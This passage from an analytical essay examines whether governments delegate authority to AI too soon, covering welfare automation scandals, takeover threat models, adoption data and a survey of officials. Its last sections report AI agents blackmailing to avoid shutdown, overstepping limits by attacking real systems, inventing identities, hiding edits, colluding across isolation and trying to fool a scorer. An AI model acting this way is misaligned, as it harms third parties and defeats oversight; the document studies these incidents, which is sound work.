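Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, instead of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that restricting access leaves everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. Government agencies that share a model have the same problem, since one flaw can make them all fail together.

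The journalist Derek Thompson questioned whether AI is normal in this sense in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument from slow adoption therefore applies to jobs and the economy, while the one about misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up. Their proposals include using AI to find security holes in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology products more carefully. They also admit that this requires many agencies to work together, which the US federal government is not known for doing well. Their preferred policy therefore needs the same state capacity that advocates of adoption hope AI will supply.

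Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting AI companies partly because it limits the freedom of people who have not caused the harm. This objection does not apply when a government limits its own use of AI. For example, a rule that no AI system may stop a family's benefits without review leaves companies free to build what they like. The rule also applies at deployment, which is where they think control belongs. Someone could accept their whole view and still want strict limits on what agencies delegate to AI.

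However, they do not want agencies to avoid AI. They warn that if governments move too slowly, private companies may take over basic public functions with less accountability. They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case has little bearing on the government roles where a failure could do the most damage.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, people should worry much more about discrimination, mass surveillance and the concentration of power than about a takeover. They consider the first three dangers extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Two government scandals show how much harm automation can do without advanced AI.

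In 2015, Australia's welfare agency began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The agency divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. This works only for people with a steady income. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. His yearly total was A$26,000, so the calculation made it look as if he had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. He then had to prove that he did not owe the money, perhaps with payslips that were several years old.

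When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, but a royal commission later heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

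The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. A small mistake, such as a missing signature, could cost a family its entire allowance for the year, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and later counts were higher. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how software scored applications for risk and raised the scores of applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications without learning why the software had picked those cases.

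Neither government used anything like a modern general-purpose AI model. Robodebt used a simple averaging rule. The Dutch risk score was somewhat more sophisticated, since Amnesty describes it as learning from past cases. But much of the damage came from the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which officials applied and courts long upheld.

These cases support the view that government automation can ruin lives without threatening humanity. But they also count against the claim that institutions vet a system before they trust it with important decisions. Australia applied Robodebt to hundreds of thousands of people without establishing that the calculation was lawful. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it continued the practice until late 2019. Nothing technical prevented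 officials from switching the scheme off at any time.

### If the danger lies in development

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have the opposite reason to think that giving AI systems government posts matters little. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that any AI system far more intelligent than people, if built using anything like current methods, will kill everyone. In the book's main scenario, an AI system escapes its developer's control and gathers money and human helpers without needing a government post. They want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

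Their book isn't about government adoption, but their view suggests an objection to worrying about it. An AI system that could defeat humanity could get whatever access it needed without a government post, and a system too weak to do so would not be an existential threat even with one. If so, giving AI systems government posts makes no difference to existential risk, and people who want to prevent a catastrophe should watch the developers.

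Events at one developer give this view some support. Platformer quotes OpenAI's report that in July 2026, AI agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. This shows that agents can obtain powerful access before anyone gives them a public role, though it doesn't show that these agents could have taken over a country.

The objection is weaker for systems that could not defeat humanity by themselves. What someone can do depends on their position as well as their ability. A general with no unusual personal powers can start a war because soldiers follow his orders. Similarly, an AI system that could not break into a weapons network might still cause a disaster if a government connected it to one. There may therefore be a middle range of ability in which a system could take over only if it had a government post.

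The objection also applies only to misaligned AI. Neither an AI-enabled coup nor gradual disempowerment requires a system that could defeat humanity by itself.

### How wide the middle range is

If AI improves quickly, systems may pass through the middle range before most governments have given them important posts. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number can describe how capable a system is at taking over. Let a be the level it needs with a government post and b the higher level it needs without one. The post decides the outcome only while the system's capability is at least a but below b. If b is k times as high as a, and the capability of the best systems doubles every d months, they spend

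T = d × log₂ k

months in the middle range. If a post is worth an eightfold increase in capability, k is 8 and the best systems need three doublings to cross the range. At one doubling every seven months, the pace that Bengio and colleagues reported for the length of tasks agents could handle, this takes 21 months. At one doubling a month, it takes three. The eightfold figure is invented, and task length is at best a rough stand-in for the ability to take over.

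A three-month window would support the objection, since an agency that takes two years to buy software would probably still be buying it when the window closed. But an agency that has already built its casework around a supplier's model may receive a much more capable version as a routine update, and that version would keep the old one's permissions. Governments that adopt AI early could therefore already have roles for AI systems when those systems enter the middle range.

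Better defences could also make the range last longer, by raising the level a system needs to take over from outside. Suppose this level doubles every e months, where e is longer than d. Then

T = log₂ k ÷ (1/d − 1/e).

With k = 8, d = 7 and e = 14, the best systems would spend 42 months in the range instead of 21. If defences improved as fast as AI did, the best systems might never leave the range. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar future, in which people using AI can still contain AI. In that future, a government post could be one of the few ways for a misaligned system to get past the defences.

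The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want could have a similar effect. If governments stopped development when the best systems were in the middle range, those systems would stay there, and which posts they held would matter for as long as the halt lasted.

### What might change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly make better AI systems. They do not think this would be enough for superintelligence, because systems would still face obstacles in the outside world. But if they are wrong, they think they will probably be wrong about their whole framework, not just some details. They also plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system that would detect when agents become capable of transforming particular fields. If agents reached that point, Narayanan and Kapoor's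 claims about outside obstacles would face a harder test.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also have less reason to trust institutions to hold AI back if agencies routinely gave capable systems authority over payments or policing before the systems had proved themselves in smaller jobs. A more serious problem for their view would be a system in a well-run agency that got around its permissions, hid what it had done and resisted removal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at level 2 of its warning scale (isolated incidents in real use). These incidents are evidence that systems can break through boundaries, but not that institutions cannot regain control afterwards.

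People who think the danger comes from developing AI would have reason to reconsider if AI stopped improving in the middle range of ability, or if a takeover depended on things that are very hard to get without official authority. Researchers could look for evidence of that dependence by giving the same model a realistic simulated task with and without official credentials. If the model regularly gained control only with the credentials, that would suggest government posts matter for models of that ability, though a more capable model might not need them.

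### Whether the same safeguards help

Someone who cared only about preventing another Robodebt would want an agency to check that a system is lawful before using it, give people reasons they can challenge, and keep enough staff to reopen cases. They would also want a tribunal's ruling against the method to suspend it for everyone, not just cancel one person's debt. These measures also reduce the risk of losing control, because people can still notice a fault, stop the system and do the work without it.

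Ordinary safeguards help less if a system avoids harming anyone who might complain. A misaligned model that favours suppliers who give it wider access could treat every benefit claimant fairly, so appeals would not expose it. The agency would need separate checks on the model itself. These safeguards are also weak in secret agencies, and they do nothing about a system that escapes from its developer.

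An agency could even make people easier to replace by reducing ordinary injustice. If it replaces a crude rule with a very accurate AI system, fewer claimants suffer, but it receives fewer complaints and has less reason to keep its caseworkers. It would still have to keep some of them and give them enough real cases to stay competent.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They expect these measures to help however AI develops, so supporting them does not require agreement about existential risk. They disagree with people who fear an AI takeover about the open release of powerful models. They favour open release because it makes the means of defence more widely available, though they accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

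## Has adoption outrun the safety work?

US government records offer a partial check on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that institutions will adopt AI slowly and try it in small jobs first. Most federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI "use cases", which range from chatbots for staff to models that support medical diagnosis. The number of use cases has grown quickly, but it is harder to tell how much authority agencies have delegated to AI or how much testing they did first.

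### Federal use in the United States

Agencies reported 710 AI use cases in 2023 and 3,611 in 2025. Estimates of the growth from 2024 to 2025 differ because they use different totals for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an official 2024 total of 1,757, which makes the increase 105%. Brookings starts from a higher total and gets 69%.

Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all reported uses in each of the three years. In 2025, agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses each, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees. More small agencies have started to report, but large ones are adding uses faster, and their share of the total rose from 69% to 76% in a year.

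Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that the increase probably reflected better reporting as well as new uses. She also pointed to NASA, whose list grew unusually fast. The mix has also shifted toward generative AI, which produces text or images. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that total AI uses at 11 agencies roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024, while generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

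About half of the listed uses had not reached a trial. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611. That share fits the prediction of slow adoption better than the total does.

The total is also a poor measure of how much authority agencies have delegated to AI. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, and some listed the same tool several times for different offices. Other uses are missing because the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain common commercial products instead of listing each use. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and the inventories leave out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency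 deployed. The public count is therefore least complete in the parts of government where a loss of control could do the most damage.

Federal agencies now use AI for more than office chores. The Justice Department listed 170 uses that support law enforcement, more than half of its total. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, about half of the total, help deliver services and process benefits.

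### What an American agency has to show first

OMB set the current rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. It classes a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is the principal basis for a decision or action that seriously affects people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before relying on it, then monitor it, keep people in a position to intervene, and offer a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless it grants itself a waiver.

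Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact in the 2025 inventory. Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. Some agencies may have tested their systems without recording it. The memorandum also gave agencies a year to comply, so some gaps may have closed since. But agencies sometimes marked the safeguards as "in progress" for systems that were already running, which means they deployed those systems prematurely.

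The definition of "high-impact" matters as much as the requirements. The Biden administration's rules covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and the Trump administration narrowed this to systems whose output is the principal basis for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 85% of those flagged under the old rules kept the stricter status. Another 32 lost it, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Systems that sort threats at FBI field offices were also among the 32. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the stricter status.

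The woman whose housing claim depended on a payment from her brother could fall into this gap. If an AI system recommends refusal and an official signs the letter, the agency can argue that the official's judgement was the principal basis. On that reading, it owes her none of the special safeguards, even if the official accepts nearly every recommendation. Two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security read the rule differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not treat uses as high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact anyway, while noting that the output was not the sole basis.

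Agencies also struggled with the earlier rules, and many asked to extend a deadline of 1 December 2024, according to a federal web page, the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. The requirements they most often wanted to postpone included independent evaluation and impact assessments, which would show whether a system was fit for its role. When OMB decided on these requests, it considered whether taking the AI offline would interrupt critical government work, so dependence on a system could already be a reason to keep it running before it had passed its checks.

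Checking AI takes people who understand it, and agencies have hired few of them. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. The yearly number of these AI jobs rose to 318 in 2024, then fell as the government cut its workforce. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies reported who the developer was. An agency can sign a contract for a system much faster than it can recruit someone able to judge the contractor's tests.

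### The Emirates' two-year target

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone further than the United States by setting a deadline. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that 50% of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. He describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" in the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. This is at least action within limits on the ladder of delegated authority.

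During the two years, the government will judge ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they make the change. A minister who holds back an AI agent for another three months of trials may look worse than a colleague who doesn't. The government has also promised a phased rollout with continuous assessment, which could offset this pressure, but only if officials can report a bad result without harming their careers.

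The UAE Cabinet approved a framework and AI training for 80,000 federal employees in May 2026. Guidance on designing services around agents followed in August, and a laboratory where ministries can develop and test them opened on 22 October. On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and endorsed FedAI, a shared platform that gives ministries access to AI models and tools. Two days later, the government named the first 17 companies and organisations to join the platform (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*).

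The strategy aims to at least halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of the results by 90%. It also calls for running at least 90% of the agents on secure government infrastructure, which would make it harder for an outsider to steal data or cut off the service. But this would not stop an agent from misunderstanding its task, or protect against a flaw that several ministries share because they use the same model through the same platform.

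In Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored*, Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI, says the government mapped all its services before it set the 50% target. It judged that about 70% of them could tolerate some use of AI. For the other 30%, the risk of a mistake was higher than the government would accept, so "we're not even looking at them". He called any agent's decision that affects a person's livelihood a red line. He also said that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for harm to a citizen, and that every federal agent must connect to a central monitoring system.

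This is a sensible way to begin, because it starts from the harm a wrong decision would do and leaves a margin between what the government has promised and what it thinks tolerable. But the government also needs evidence of how often agents make mistakes in each service and whether staff could correct them. Al Olama himself said that the UAE does not yet know the technology's full capabilities.

The red line will also be hard to draw. He gave the renewal of some documents as an example of lower risk, but a shopkeeper may have to close her shop if an agent misreads her tenancy contract and her trade licence lapses. One of the first federal agents works on tax auditing, where a mistake could cost a business far more. If it only prepares material for human auditors, it doesn't cross the line as long as they check its work.

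So far, most of the agents handle routine transactions. WAM (2026), the state news agency, reports that in July the emirate of Ajman completed the country's first trade licence renewal by an AI agent. If the shop's tenancy contract has run out, the agent arranges to renew that first. Abu Dhabi's service platform automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments. In Dubai, the transport authority's assistant can pay a driver's fines and then renew the vehicle's registration in one conversation.

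Dubai's electricity and water authority says it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous and AI-enhanced in less than 90 days. The change may have been less dramatic than that figure suggests, since a framework for matching payments to accounts supports 13 of the 16. Most of WAM's examples also come from individual emirates, whereas the 50% target is the federal government's. The federal examples are mainly assistants for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support.

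The government might therefore reach its target without delegating much, by counting many renewals and payments as transformed services. It might also find in early 2028 that it has run out of easy services and is still short of 50%. It would then be tempted to reclassify some of the difficult ones. The risk of losing control depends far more on which of these happens than on whether the government reaches 50%.

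### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system a higher title than any in the UAE. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the state's online services portal, as the minister for public procurement. He said it would make public tenders free of corruption.

Diella was not legally a minister. The president's decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running a "virtual minister", so a human politician still answered for whatever it did. This is better than a legal fiction that leaves nobody accountable, but it puts the system's independence in doubt. If Rama controls the software that judges the bids, he or his staff could influence who wins a contract by changing the software's instructions.

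Diella's developers soon became a larger worry than its autonomy. In December 2025, a court ordered house arrest for the director of the state agency that developed Diella, after prosecutors accused her of rigging tenders. The accusation concerned people, not the AI system, but it shows why an agency that adopts AI to prevent corruption needs outsiders to check who can alter the system. A Cabinet title doesn't show that an AI system has a minister's power, so Diella is weak evidence of how far governments have gone in handing over command.

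### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

The European Union's AI Act was meant to require more evidence before governments use AI on people. It classes many public uses as high-risk, including systems that decide who qualifies for benefits and some used by police and immigration officials. Developers must manage the risks of these systems, document how the systems work and design them to allow human oversight. Public bodies must also assess how most of these systems would affect fundamental rights before using them.

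These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2027 for this group of uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it offers no protection in the settings where Apollo Research most wants limits on deployment.

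The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents. An agent needs an identity that other systems can verify, permissions that someone can withdraw, and protection against hidden instructions. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for public comments on securing agents, and in February it announced a programme on agent standards. Only two months later, the UAE set its target for moving half of its government to agents.

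AI capabilities have grown during these delays. A common measure is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an agent can complete by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), both put the doubling time at about four months, down from the seven months that Bengio and colleagues reported for the period since 2019. If the length doubles every d months, then over a process that takes c months it grows by a factor of

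2^(c/d).

The table applies this to several government processes. The growth figures are calculations that assume a steady pace, which may not last.

| Process | Months | Growth if tasks double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US approval to collect some kinds of feedback from the public | up to 9 | 5 times | 2 times |
| From one federal AI inventory to the next | 12 | 8 times | 3 times |
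| Delay to the EU's duties for high-risk public uses | 16 | 16 times | 5 times |
| Start of US budget planning to the start of the fiscal year | 18 | 23 times | 6 times |
| The UAE's target period | 24 | 64 times | 11 times |

AI systems' ability to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into danger in a government office. Researchers measure this ability mostly on software work, and METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot give reliable readings above 16 hours. An agency may also keep using an old model for years, so that it still uses the system it tested even though the technology has advanced elsewhere.

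Evidence about a particular model is useful only until the supplier replaces that model, but some rules keep working after the change. A rule that no AI system may stop a family's benefits without review works just as well for next year's model, as long as the reviewer can still follow the case.

Federal agencies normally grant a system security approval after assessing it at a single point in time, and major changes trigger a new assessment. Companies and other respondents told the government that such requirements struggle to keep pace with AI, and Brookings treats them mainly as an obstacle to adoption. They are, but reassessing a system after a major change also keeps the evidence about it current. A faster method of reassessment would help both adoption and safety, whereas dropping the requirement would speed up adoption but leave agencies without up-to-date evidence.

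### What national security officials expect

People who work in national security are not confident that their institutions can keep up. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 officials and experts for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. The answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

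About half of the survey's respondents put the probability of such a loss of control at 33% or higher. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, misreports this median as 33% of respondents expecting a loss of control, which is a different and less worrying result.

The survey results are also best read as the views of a well-informed group, not as an estimate of what American officials in general believe. The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the 111 people who took part between April and July 2026, 87% were current or former US government staff, with a median of ten years' experience. More than 93% of all respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors accept that the sample may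 overrepresent people particularly interested in AI risk. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, has campaigned to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by a loss of control. The press release describes a scenario with no way to regain it. Yet only 26% put the probability of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Respondents may think people could permanently lose control of AI without mass deaths, or they may have had milder failures in mind, of the kind the European code of practice also covers.

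The survey also asked for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite figures for both this limit and the actual risk. Of those 56, 61% (about 34 people) put the actual risk at or above their limit. About a quarter of respondents said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

Respondents' reports about their own institutions may be more reliable than their forecasts, because many had worked there for years. Asked for the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response and 48% the legal and regulatory framework. In written answers, several said the government could not test AI systems independently and had to rely on what suppliers told it. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Another believed leaders had paid too much attention to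 risk and were holding back innovation.

They were also divided on whether the government would get a warning. While 39% doubted that reliable signs would precede human-level AI, another 39% were confident that they would, and 5% were very confident. Nearly half said that operators' ability to detect and correct an agent that exceeded its limits would depend entirely on how an agency had set it up, and 26% thought that detecting and correcting such an agent would be difficult or impossible. These answers predate the disclosures in late July and August 2026 of AI agents breaking out of their test environments, which might have made respondents more pessimistic.

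### Where deployment is premature

Governments show little sign of having adopted AI too soon for drafting and search. Officials can compare a draft with the file, and an agency can go back to writing its own letters within a day. The exception is drafting for top officials. In September 2026 Abu Dhabi's Executive Council first used an AI platform that analyses proposals and prepares summaries before its meetings. If a summary leaves out the main objection to a plan, the council may approve the plan without knowing about the objection. Comparing such summaries with the full documents for a few months would provide useful evidence with little effort.

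Many US agencies are using AI advice too soon, at least for decisions that matter a lot to someone. The rules require tests and impact assessments for high-impact uses, but the public record is incomplete for most of those already deployed. Agencies have mainly failed to do known work on time, and they could fix much of the problem without any advance in AI safety. The problem is serious for anyone a system wrongly flags to investigators, but it makes an existential loss of control more likely only if AI advice spreads to more powerful decisions while agencies lose the staff who could question it.

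Approval is harder to assess because the American inventories contain so little information about it. An agency can truthfully report that an official approves every decision without reporting that she has two minutes for each. It would help to know how long officials spend on a case and how often they overrule the system. If an official overrules it in one case out of 5,000, either the system is extremely accurate or she has stopped checking its decisions. An agency could find out which by slipping in some cases with known errors. Until it has done so, it should not count her approval as a safeguard.

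Agents that act alone within limits are defensible for the simplest transactions. When an agent renews a vehicle registration, staff can check the result against a few clear rules and reverse it if it is wrong. The UAE's first renewals can therefore produce the sort of evidence a cautious government would want, but only about renewals. A record of 100,000 correct ones would be almost no evidence of whether an agent can judge a tax dispute. The deadline, however, is premature, because the government promised to move half of its work to agents before it could know how well they would do most of it. It could remove much of the problem by letting a ministry miss the target without penalty when its trials go badly.

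Command is premature everywhere, because no government has evidence to justify letting an AI system direct other agencies or use force on its own authority. In the most extreme case, the use of nuclear weapons, 96% of the surveyed officials and experts said that a human must make the decision. There is less agreement about the steps that lead toward command. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be reasonable for software that sorts maintenance records, but as a general rule it means accepting that AI systems will get authority before there is evidence to justify it. Because the Defense Department is exempt from the federal inventory, the public cannot compare how much authority the department has delegated to AI with how much testing it has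 done.

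## Do current AI systems stay within the authority they are given?

A government gives an AI agent authority too early if it does not know whether the agent will stay within that authority. Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that agents usually stay within their limits, but that capable ones sometimes overstep them when they cannot finish a task in the permitted way. Most of this evidence comes from cybersecurity tests run with some safeguards switched off, and almost none of it concerns agents doing government casework.

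An AI agent may overstep its authority to help it finish its assigned task, much as a clerk might borrow a colleague's password to clear a backlog. It may also overstep to gain or keep power for an aim of its own. A government needs to know which, because clearer instructions might stop an agent that is only trying to finish its task but would not stop one that is seeking power.

### Simulated offices in 2025

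Anthropic ran the best-known early tests in 2025, when it gave its Claude Opus 4 model access to internal emails at a simulated company. In one run, the emails suggested that the company would shut the model down, and the model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reported that blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in up to 96% of the scenarios. Other developers' models behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions.

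According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs of one such test, even when the researchers told it that its replacement would have similar values. In another test, set in a fictional drug company, the model reported signs of manipulated clinical trial data to two US regulators and a newsroom, though nobody had asked it to. A benefits agency could not use an agent that might decide on its own to send a claimant's file to a newspaper, even though many people would approve of the model's motive in the drug company test.

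The researchers designed these scenarios to put a model under pressure, so 96% is not an estimate of how often an office agent would blackmail someone. Anthropic has since revised its safety training. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now attributes the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive, and claims to have removed the behaviour from newer models.

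That claim is hard to check, because newer models often recognise the tests. When Anthropic ran an expanded set of these scenarios on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic said it decided not to publish full results because it did not trust them to show how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Later case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe less dramatic misconduct, such as an agent altering records, hiding a code change or coaching a person who acts on its behalf. A payments office has more reason to worry about altered records than about blackmail.

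### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. The public cannot get the models without these filters.

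In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer still refused the code.

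AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and their colleagues stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and only general security monitoring detected it, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

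The behavior was "unsanctioned", but AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. A mistake in AISI's prompt for some runs also led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. A human employee could fairly complain about both, but few would respond by inventing false identities. In some runs, an agent behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

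AISI cannot yet say when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, chance alone could have moved that figure a good deal. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a share p in n runs, its limits are

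(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 10/122 and n = 122, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI's figures also allow a rough breakdown by model. Both of the actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs must belong to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
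|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The average of 8.2% therefore describes none of the models well. The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent and they were not. One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

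Statisticians allow for such clustering by shrinking the sample. If runs come in groups of m, and r measures how alike the runs in a group are, the effective number of runs is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

If m were 12 and r were 0.2, which are invented values, the 122 runs would give about as much information as 38 independent runs, and the interval would widen to between 3% and 21%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

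Earlier that month, agents at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises examining what the agents had done. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

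OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data from a program by exploiting one particular weakness, and was told that no other method would count. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited this way, which they had not intended. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cyber filters turned off.

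OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They quickly worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the task. They could have submitted those answers, but they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

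The 700 agents were at most a few per cent of all those that OpenAI launched. But over 90% of the agents already active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined it, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. An agent's chance of exceeding its authority evidently depended a great deal on which other agents it was in contact with.

This case matters for a government that plans to have copies of one model check each other. The agents were supposed to be separate, yet they found each other, divided up the work and appointed coordinators. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain their behavior. An office that wanted its agents to cooperate on casework would probably train them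 to do so too.

OpenAI had also had a warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal software repository that they were also using to leave each other messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the repository and restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents were communicating through the new repository. Early on 12 July, many of the attacking agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Independent investigators later found that OpenAI's agents had communicated through more than ten previously undisclosed websites, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*.

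The METR and Redwood account is the most detailed from outside OpenAI, but it has limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information. The dataset was so large that the investigators left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found a number of errors by these agents and could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

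### Anthropic's incidents and the government websites

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had compromised the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, with the first incident in April. It had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic said none of them had deliberately tried to escape.

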